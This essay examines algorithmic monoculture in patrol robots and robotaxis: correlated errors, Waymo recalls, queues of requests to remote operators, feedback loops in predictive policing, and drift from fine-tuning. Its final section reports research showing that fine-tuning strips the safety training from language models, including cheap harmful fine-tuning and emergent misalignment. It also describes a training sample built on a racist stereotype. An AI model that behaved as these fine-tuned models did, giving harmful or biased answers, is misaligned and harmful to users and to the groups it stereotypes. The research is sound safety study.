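Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender usually wrongs nobody. If one manager hires only people with purple shoelaces, rejected applicants can try elsewhere. Monoculture becomes wrong when one algorithm makes the same arbitrary decision across a whole sector and shuts a person out of most opportunities. They name criminal justice as an area where other rights can make even an isolated arbitrary decision wrongful. A mistaken police stop may therefore be wrong even if it happens in only one city.

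*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the number of people whom every system fails by the number expected if the systems failed independently. With two cities and a 5% error rate, independent systems would both fail 0.25% of people, while a shared system would fail the same 5% in both, which gives a ratio of 20. In the paper's experiments on census and credit data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate examples from the same source. The ratios for racial groups stayed near 1, so an audit that compares only groups could miss a person whom every robot misreads. Creel and Hellman make the same point about standard tests of fairness.

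Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm may be the next firm's top choice among those left. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a different hiring market and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

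However, Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. They accept that if every firm instead hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people get a job when the algorithms differ. Police alerts are closer to this second case, because a robot warns everybody above its threshold and the number of warnings has no limit.

For alerts, though, the comparison partly favours the shared system. A job applicant needs only one acceptance, but even one false flag is a harm, and 9,500 people are never falsely flagged under the shared system, compared with 6,634 under separate systems. If a flag leads only to a spoken reminder, eight reminders for one person may be no worse than one each for eight people. But if it leads to a stop and a search, a person stopped in every city has a much stronger complaint.

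### Would robots of different makes fail differently?

Buying robots from several makers, as Hangzhou has begun to do, helps only if the makers' models make different mistakes. Recent measurements on language models suggest that they may not.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, in which most questions had ten answer choices, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although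 no public information links the two.

Two models can share wrong answers more often than chance predicts without being unusually alike, because some wrong answers are much more common across all models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely models in general are to give each wrong answer, and counts only the agreement beyond that. This correction helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but it matters less to a person whom both have misread. If a helmet causes every model to make the same mistake, that is still a shared fault that a buyer of two makes wants to avoid.

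A newer paper, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026), supports this. It tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on each question had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families. The results changed little when the researchers removed doubtful answers from the answer key, which suggests that mistakes in the key did not produce most of the correlation.

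*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types of grading software, one of which uses language models. Both types made errors on the same cases, so passing difficult cases from one to the other helped only slightly. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, a shared habit of reading instructions literally, or disagreement among the human graders who supplied the correct marks.

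Kim and colleagues also simulated the consequences for hiring, with 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, around 20% received none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject, so errors don't explain the whole gap.

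None of these correlations is a value of *r* for patrol robots, which mostly classify images. Bommasani and colleagues ran a closer test, using classifiers that found earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some classifiers started from a shared foundation model, a large general model that engineers adapt to particular tasks, and others were trained from scratch on the photographs alone. Surprisingly, the classifiers trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same people. The researchers suspect that these classifiers had learned the quirks of one narrow dataset, and that the foundation model's broader training reduced this effect. Among classifiers built on the foundation model, those that used its original weights shared more failures than those whose weights were retrained.

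Robots from two makers could make the same mistakes because both were trained on the same public collection of street images, even if they had no code in common. To check, a police force would have to show both robots the same difficult images and count how many both get wrong, since it can't tell from the brand names.

### One software fault, several cities

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides the clearest examples of shared software failing on real streets. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup, angled across two lanes, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

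According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. Both cars ran the same prediction software and encountered the same unusual object, so after the first crash, the second was very likely. Waymo began to send out a fix nine days later, too late to help the second car. KERO, a Californian television station, reported that the recall could cover up to 444 vehicles.

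The school-bus fault affected a much larger fleet. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

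The obstruction feature had not caused this behaviour before. A change to another part of the software triggered the fault, and the release introduced it in every city at once. The report lists 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. A bad batch of a mechanical part, by contrast, might affect only some of the vehicles.

School districts in two states recorded the violations. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025), the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six more in Georgia. Nobody was hurt in the Atlanta cases, and Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the defect.

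The August release cannot explain all 25 cases. Waymo's report links 12 citations to it, and the Atlanta count goes back to May, before the release. Waymo's cars evidently had other problems with school buses, which the defect made worse.

The same pattern recurred in 2026, when Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* lists six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Newer equipment can have the same fault as older equipment. Another recall that year, of 3,791 vehicles, covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, according to the NHTSA filing.

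### Shared links and shared helpers

A fleet can also stop when every robot's software works as intended. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human operator to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

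At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the cars had coped at first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that problems grew in the evening as more cars reached dark traffic signals and requested checks. The surge in requests also delayed responses on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes.

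Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software did contribute, because every car followed the same rule about when to request confirmation. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. When traffic signals went dark across a city, all the cars sought help from the same people.

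Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If operators handle each car separately, they may advise one to move when another has to move first. Smith also considers whether the mobile network had failed or the cars had rejected the operators' advice. Waymo's later account supports the simpler explanation that there were too many requests.

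On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on ring roads and other main routes in Wuhan, in central China, apparently because of a data link problem. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said 100 or more cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives a range of 80 to 100 and traces the failure to a loss of contact between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The cars then stopped on the spot because the system treated that as the lowest-risk response.

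When about 100 cars stopped on fast roads, other drivers ran into some of them from behind, though stopping may be a reasonable response for a single faulty car on a quiet street. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the back seat brought effective help. Police reported no injuries and said in their first statement that the cause was still under investigation, so the explanation in the Ifeng article may not be the official one. Neither account mentions an attacker, but someone who gained control of such a link could cause the same disruption deliberately.

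Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. On 16 June, China finished drafting a compulsory national safety standard for automated driving systems and submitted it for approval. The draft would require a vehicle to respond reasonably using its own onboard system, without leaving the problem to remote staff, if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. In July, China began allowing robotaxis again after a suspension of several months, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

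The draft standard is for road vehicles, and it is unclear whether patrol robots face a similar requirement. Losing its link would probably affect a T2 less than a robotaxi, because the T2 moves and recognises offences without remote control. It could perhaps still warn riders, but it couldn't send records to the early warning centre or connect a passer-by to the police. There is no public account of what it does when the link fails. If it stops where it is, the 98-kilogram robot could be an obstacle in the middle of a crossing, and if several cities share the link, this could happen at many crossings at once.

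### When the operators run out

The San Francisco jam is easier to understand with a small calculation. Suppose 100 robots share five remote operators, and each request takes an average of two minutes. One operator can answer 30 requests an hour, so five can answer 150. A robot that needs help stands still until an operator has finished with it.

If each active robot makes one request an hour, the operators receive fewer than 100 requests an hour and have time to spare. If the requests arrive at random, a robot waits about 17 seconds for a response, and about four robots are standing still at any moment.

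Now suppose a power cut raises the rate to six requests an hour per active robot. If all the robots kept moving, they would send 600 requests an hour. They can't, because robots in the queue are standing still and send no new requests. The queue grows until the remaining active robots send just as many requests as the operators can answer. If *a* robots are active, then

$$6a = 150 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 25$$

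The other 75 are stuck. On average, a robot works for ten minutes and then stands still for 30.

| Requests per hour from each active robot | Robots stuck at any time | Minutes from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 |
| 6 | 75 | 30 |

The operators cope comfortably at one request an hour, but at two, a quarter of the fleet stands still. A company that has seen only ordinary days could easily believe it has enough operators. The real situation can be worse than in the table, because a stuck robot may block others and cause further requests.

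A local problem can delay answers to robots in other cities because they all share one queue. Suppose 20 of the 100 robots are in the city with the power cut and the other 80 are elsewhere, still making one request an hour each. If the operators answer requests in the order they arrive, the average wait for an answer rises from about two minutes to about six in every city.

More staff would help, but even if every request were answered immediately, about 17 of the 100 robots would be receiving help at any moment during the power cut. The company would need at least 17 operators, more than three times its usual number, within minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told the San Francisco hearing it can add remote staff as demand grows. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, doubted that a city should rely on operators in the Philippines during an emergency.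 For this queue, where operators are located matters much less than how quickly extra ones can start work.

Waymo's other change addresses the cause by letting the company notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars needn't ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the example, this would bring the rate back towards one request an hour without new staff. However, it relies on the link to the cars, which seems to have failed in Wuhan.

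For the T2, the more likely bottleneck is the early warning centre. The robots don't wait for its answer, so many false reports at once wouldn't stop them moving. But the reports would pile up, and hurried officers would be more likely to approve them without checking them properly.

### One repair for the whole fleet

Shared software also has a big advantage, because one repair can reach every robot. Waymo updated its whole fleet within about a month of the crashes with the towed pickup, which is faster than anyone could retrain every human driver.

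Rare faults also appear sooner in a large fleet. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of service, and each robot works nine hours a day. In a city with 15 robots and its own software, the fault would appear about once every 74 days. In a fleet of 200, it would appear about every six days, and engineers could compare the cases. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on one algorithm than on many interacting ones.

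The school-bus case supports part of this argument. Waymo's engineers noticed an increase in violations, found the cause in October and sent a fix to every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. But in a letter of 20 November, Austin's school district counted five more violations since 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix, but that explanation no longer applied by 1 December, when Waymo received its 20th Austin citation of the school year, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports.

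Remote assistance, another part that a fleet shares, can produce the same violation. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from January 2026 in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote operator in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. The software had stopped the car correctly, but the human check meant to make it safer led it to drive on.

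Another car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to local radio station Talk1370. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. Some of the later violations may have had other causes, which the regulator is now trying to determine.

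The freeway problem has also returned. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet. At the time of the recall, Waymo had no final fix and had taken its cars off freeways nationwide, which a central operator can do quickly. A police force that found a similar fault in its robots might have to withdraw them all, and a city that had replaced officers with robots would then be short of both officers and robots.

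Fast updates can also spread new faults, as the August 2025 release did. Fast repair is therefore an advantage only if testing finds most bad releases before they reach robots on patrol.

### Human officers make shared mistakes too

Police officers' mistakes are also correlated, because officers attend the same academies, follow the same orders and may have the same prejudices. Comparing a robot fleet with perfectly independent officers would therefore be unfair. Human drivers repeat one another's mistakes too. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus in January were ordinary passenger vehicles. School Transportation News reports that drivers illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Waymo's 20 citations are far fewer, but comparing the two groups requires knowing how often each met a stopped bus, and neither figure includes that.

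Prejudice varies among human decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms could still expect fairer treatment at many others. If something similar holds for police officers, a person treated unfairly by one officer has a reasonable chance of meeting a fairer one the next day. But a person whom the T2's vision model misreads can't expect another T2 to do better until the model changes or a city adjusts its settings.

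Human habits also change gradually and at different times, except when a new order or law takes effect. Waymo's cars in every city could get the school-bus defect within weeks because they all received the same software release.

A shared system may still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. Suppose officers in the eight cities independently misjudged 5% of innocent people, while a shared robot system misjudged 1%. Of the 10,000 people, the officers would wrongly flag 3,366 at least once, and the robots would wrongly flag 100. Those 100 would be flagged in all eight cities, so the case for the robots would depend partly on whether one complaint could correct the error everywhere.

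## How can identical robots come to police two cities differently?

The eight-city examples assumed that a shared system misreads the same proportion of people everywhere. Real cities differ, so two patrol robots with identical weights can treat residents quite differently. This can happen without any learning if the streets differ enough. Robots can also diverge because their own records determine where they patrol next, or because further training changes their weights.

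No maker or police force appears to have published a comparison of how identical patrol robots behave in two cities. The evidence comes from simulations of police patrols, a few field trials of crime-forecasting software, and laboratory work on language models and robot models.

### One policy on different streets

The T2's developers studied 28 junctions, all in Hangzhou, according to People's Daily. The robot now works in about eight cities. Unless SUPCON has since collected data elsewhere, a vision model trained on Hangzhou's riders now has to classify riders with different helmets, e-bikes and habits.

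Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of riders in dark helmets and 20% of riders in pale ones. If *q* is the share of helmets that are pale, the false-alarm rate among all helmeted riders is

$$f = 0.20\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)$$

City A and City B differ only in fashion. In each city, 2,000 riders pass a robot, 100 of them without a helmet, and the robot detects 95 of those 100.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
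| Share of helmets that are pale | 5% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.95% | 8.6% |
| Correct warnings | 95 | 95 |
| False warnings | 37 | 163 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 28% | 63% |

Comparing the two robots' model weights would reveal no difference. A careful test in City A would give a false-alarm rate below 2%, less than a quarter of the rate in City B. Testers could have predicted City B's rate by recording errors separately for pale and dark helmets and counting the helmets of each colour in City B, but they would first have had to suspect that colour matters.

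Light and weather have similar effects. The Reuters report on the T2 mentions thousands of hours of tests, including in rush-hour traffic and poor weather, but gives no separate error rate for either. Two robots in the same city may perform differently if only one faces the low evening sun. If rain mainly causes robots to miss offences, a wet city will appear more law-abiding than it is.

Even the timing of traffic lights can matter, because the T2 reports people only after three reminders. Suppose it repeats a reminder every 15 seconds. A rider who stops over the line at the start of a 25-second red light hears two reminders and rides away. At a 60-second light, the same rider hears the third reminder after 30 seconds, and if they are still over the line, the robot sends a record to the early warning centre. Robots in a city with long red lights would therefore report more people to the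 police for the same behaviour.

A robot can detect something correctly and still accuse someone wrongly, because laws differ between cities. Suppose City A bans all passengers on e-bikes, while City B allows a parent to carry a young child. The robot correctly detects a passenger in both cities, but its warning to the parent in City B is wrong. To avoid this, the software would have to estimate the passenger's age, which is much harder than counting people.

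Vaguer categories depend even more on the place. The digital-rights group EFF argues that a robot looking for "suspicious" people might pick out anyone in a hood, a jogger, or a pedestrian hurrying through rain. Hoods and hurrying are more common in a cold, wet city than in a warm, dry one, so the same robot might flag more people there. EFF offers no measurements and was writing about Knightscope's robots in the United States, but its argument applies to any system that looks for suspicious behaviour, as Shenzhen's robot police station is meant to do.

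How well test results from one city apply to another depends on the task. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that findings carry over fairly well for AI built for one defined task, because what counts as a correct answer stays the same. They expect findings about general-purpose language models to carry over poorly, because open-ended answers often have no agreed standard and behaviour that is harmless in one setting may do harm in another.

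The T2 contains both types of model. Its helmet detector has a defined task, and a new city could measure its error rate with a few thousand labelled images. The helmet example shows that even a task this narrow needs that check. The language model that answers passers-by is harder to test. If it explained Hangzhou's e-bike rules to a rider in another province, the answer could be fluent and correct for Hangzhou but wrong where the rider is.

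### When patrols feed their own data

Since September, Hangzhou's robots have been able to stay longer where more people are breaking the rules. This could create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. A robot finds offences only where it goes. If it then returns to where it has found more offences, a small early difference between districts can last.

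*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has one patrol a day and two districts, East and West, with equal crime. The urn starts with one ball for each district.

1. Draw a ball at random, patrol the district it stands for, and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol finds an offence, add another ball for that district.
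3. Repeat the next day.

If the first offence is found in East, the urn holds two East balls and one West ball, so the next patrol goes to East with a probability of two-thirds. From the start, there are three possible results after two finds, each with a probability of one-third: three East balls and one West, two of each, or one East and three West. After any number of finds, all possible divisions of the balls are equally likely.

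East's share of the patrols eventually settles at a random value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The chance that one of the two districts gets at least 80% is therefore 40%. Of eight cities that started out identical, about three would end up with a split of 80–20 or more uneven. The split would look justified in the records, because a district with 80% of the patrols also has about 80% of the recorded offences.

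More generally, if the urn starts with *a* East balls and *b* West balls, East's long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. A long, balanced record therefore makes extreme splits rare. If the urn starts with ten balls for each district, only about one city in 300 would reach an 80–20 split.

But a long record also preserves an old imbalance. In later simulations, Ensign and colleagues used two districts of Oakland, California, that had 609 and 379 past incidents. If crime had been equal from then on, the first district would have kept about 62% of the patrols indefinitely. So identical robots could patrol two cities differently for years because human officers had patrolled them differently before the robots arrived.

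Ensign and colleagues also proved that if a patrol finds an offence 11% of the time in East and 10% in West, all patrols eventually go to East, although dividing them in proportion to crime would send only 52% there. East gains balls slightly faster, and each new ball brings more patrols, which add more balls.

A complete takeover can take a very long time. In this example, the number of East balls grows roughly as the number of West balls to the power 1.1. Without early luck on either side, East would hold 90% of the balls only after about 35 billion recorded offences. For districts with similar crime rates, an early accident or an inherited imbalance is therefore a much more realistic danger than a complete takeover.

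Discarding old crime records makes patrols concentrate in one district faster. Forecasting software usually gives more weight to recent crimes, so Ensign and colleagues added a 1% chance that each ball, which represents a crime record in their model, would disappear after every round. Based on estimated drug use, one of the two Oakland districts should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

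### Correcting the records

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose giving a found offence less influence where patrols are frequent. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to East and 10 to West, and patrols in both districts find an offence 10% of the time. The patrols then record nine offences in East and one in West. Dividing each number by the district's share of patrols gives 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 for East and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for West, which correctly shows equal crime.

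They implemented the idea by randomly discarding records. If 90% of patrols go to East, the software discards 90% of the offences found there and 10% of those found in West. In their simulations, the share of patrols then settled close to the true share of crime. An engineer can apply this filter to the data without changing the forecasting software. The filter can't help with a district that gets no patrols, because there are no patrol records to correct.

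The correction also doesn't fix misreadings. Suppose East and West have the same helmet fashions as City A and City B, and the robot counts every warning as an offence. For every 2,000 riders, the record would show 132 offences in East and 258 in West, although each district had 100. Even with the correction, West would end up with 66% of the patrols. Differences between streets can therefore feed the loop, and police would notice only if they measured the vision model's errors in each district.

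### What simulations and field trials found

The urn model grew out of a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area. They fed it Oakland's drug-crime records and compared its forecasts with an estimate, based on public-health data, of where drug users lived. The program repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, many of them poor or home to minorities, and its forecasts moved further from the estimate.

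*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) summarises their explanation that arrest data are a by-product of police activity. A program trained on these data therefore predicts where police will make arrests rather than where all crime happens.

Ensign and colleagues then ran PredPol itself in 300 simulated years, each starting from the same Oakland data. The program retrained every day on the previous 180 days of records. Its division of patrols between two districts varied widely from run to run, so identical cities using the same program could end up with different patrols. With the correction, the forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right value.

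A brief rise in crime or one inaccurate forecast could be enough to start the loop, according to *FairSense* (2025), which presents a method for simulating fairness over long periods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, a simpler method that sends officers where recorded crime has been densest over the past month or year.

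The simulation covered eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and with or without reports from the public. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven settings and usually the fairest on average. However, inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, but in only six under one version of hot spots policing and three under the other. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear in a longer simulation.

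The direction of the bias depended on the data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. Two cities could therefore run the same program and gradually concentrate on different groups because they gave it different types of record. Semsar and colleagues assumed that every crime was recorded and that patrols deterred no one, so their results don't forecast what would happen in Baltimore.

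There is less evidence from real streets. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues summarise, compared days when human analysts chose 20 hot spots with days when an algorithm did. It found no significant difference in the racial breakdown of arrests between the two. The trial did not test how the algorithm would change after months of retraining on its own results.

### Objections to the feedback argument

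The strict urn model uses only offences that patrols find themselves. Most police forces also record calls from the public, which don't depend on where the patrols went. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for this mixed case. With offence rates of 11% in East and 10% in West, and public reports that reflect these rates correctly, it gives the following results:

| Influence of public reports on the record | Long-run share of patrols in East |
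|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Reports therefore remove most of the problem in this example, even if they have only half the influence. But they would help the T2 very little, because while people call the police about burglaries, presumably hardly anyone calls about a rider without a helmet or a scooter over the stop line. Nearly every record of such an offence comes from a robot, a fixed camera or an officer on the spot.

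Reports can also introduce their own bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which residents of some districts reported a smaller share of the crimes they suffered. The forecasts gave those districts too few hot spots, whatever their true crime rates. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists differences in reporting and feedback loops among the risks of hot-spot mapping, and gives West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as a British example of such mapping.

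Deterrence also counteracts the loop. If a robot's presence reduces offences, as SUPCON claims, the robot finds fewer offences where it spends more time. Two otherwise equal districts would then slowly return to an even split of patrol time. SUPCON's 40% figure would be encouraging here if independent measurements confirmed it.

Police can also check for a loop by sending some patrols to places chosen at random. Suppose a force sends 1,000 such patrols, half to East and half to West, and about 10% of the patrols in each district find an offence. The force could then estimate each district's rate to within about three percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish 10% from 11%, but easily precise enough to show that an 80–20 split does not reflect a difference in crime.

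A field trial in Pittsburgh shows that randomisation is practical. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes forecasts that used selected offence reports and emergency calls but no arrest data. In the trial, an area with persistently high crime could be a target at most half the time. Without randomisation, patrols would have gone to some of these areas almost every week. The researchers recommend including temporary hot spots to spread patrols more evenly across the city.

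It is unclear whether any patrol robot is part of such a loop. The T2 moves between pre-set positions and the police can dispatch it, so officers can interrupt a loop, or create one if they follow the robot's own warning counts. A robot would be fairly safe from such loops if it turned round and checked every side of a junction before deciding where to stay, but not if it relied on last month's totals.

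### Further training and forgetting

Fixed weights rule out a third source of divergence, fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new examples. If some of those weights also supported an older skill, that skill can get worse, and the errors measured during training don't reflect the loss because none of the new examples test that skill. A severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

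A model with a single weight shows how this leads to drift, a gradual change in behaviour away from what testers approved. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the best value for the maker's original test. The streets of City A favour +1 and those of City B favour −1. Each night, local training moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance, so in City A its value after *t* nights is

$$w_t = 1 - 0.9^t$$

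After ten nights, the weight is +0.65 in City A and −0.65 in City B. If the error is the square of the distance from the best value, the results are as follows:

| Test | Error before local training | Error of City A's robot after ten nights |
|---|---|---|
| City A's streets | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Maker's original test | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| City B's streets | 1.00 | 2.73 |

City A's police would see only the improvement. The loss would appear if someone repeated the maker's test or moved the robot to City B. Mixing old examples into the training limits the damage. If half the influence came from the original data, the weight would settle at +0.5 instead of continuing towards +1.

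Forgetting is a well-known problem in robotics. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Engineers usually make them by fine-tuning a model that already understands images and text. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this fine-tuning often weakens the model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. The paper attributes the loss to the mismatch between the vast internet data used to train the original model and the robot recordings used to fine-tune it.

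Their solution is to describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, so that the new data resemble the old. Engineers can then train a small set of added weights and leave the rest largely unchanged. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) discusses other remedies. Freezing the original model protects it but limits how well it can adapt to controlling a body. Mixing text tasks into the robot training also works but requires a lot of extra training. The paper's own method merges weights after fine-tuning, with no further training.

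Teaching a model to control a robot is a much bigger change than adjusting a helmet detector to local streets, so one local update would probably erase less than the training in these studies did. But a city that updated its robots every night would make hundreds of small changes a year. In the example with one weight, the weight reached +0.65 in steps of 0.1 or less.

### How fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

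A model can also lose its safeguards. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive answers, and these behaviours depend on the same weights as everything else the model does.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on popular collections of ordinary questions and tasks. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received the worst rating.

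| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that practice at being helpful may have made them more willing to help with anything. Mixing in examples of safe answers reduced the damage but did not undo it. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 31.8% without such examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Faster training and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, so two cities that trained on the same data with different settings could lose different amounts of safety.

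Explicitly harmful data did far more damage. Ten examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational, so the code's apparent purpose seems to matter as well as its content.

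Later experiments found the same effect with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal signals as it answered lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage also varied widely between test questions. A short test with a few standard questions could therefore easily miss it. Testers may eventually learn which questions to ask, because the model's internal signals before the harmful training partly predicted which answers would get worse.

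In the experiment closest to a patrol robot, Gulati and Raval (*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a Google model that interprets images and is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Their training set paired photographs of faces with racist stereotypes. In one example, the answer describes a Black teenager as a gang member because of a gold chain.

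They then asked the model about 250 unrelated everyday images. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question, which raises the average. The average was 1.4 before training and 71 afterwards, or 39 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of answers that were bad.

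The paper gives the same score, 39.12, for both the 10% run and a run in which all the data were harmful but far fewer weights could change, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

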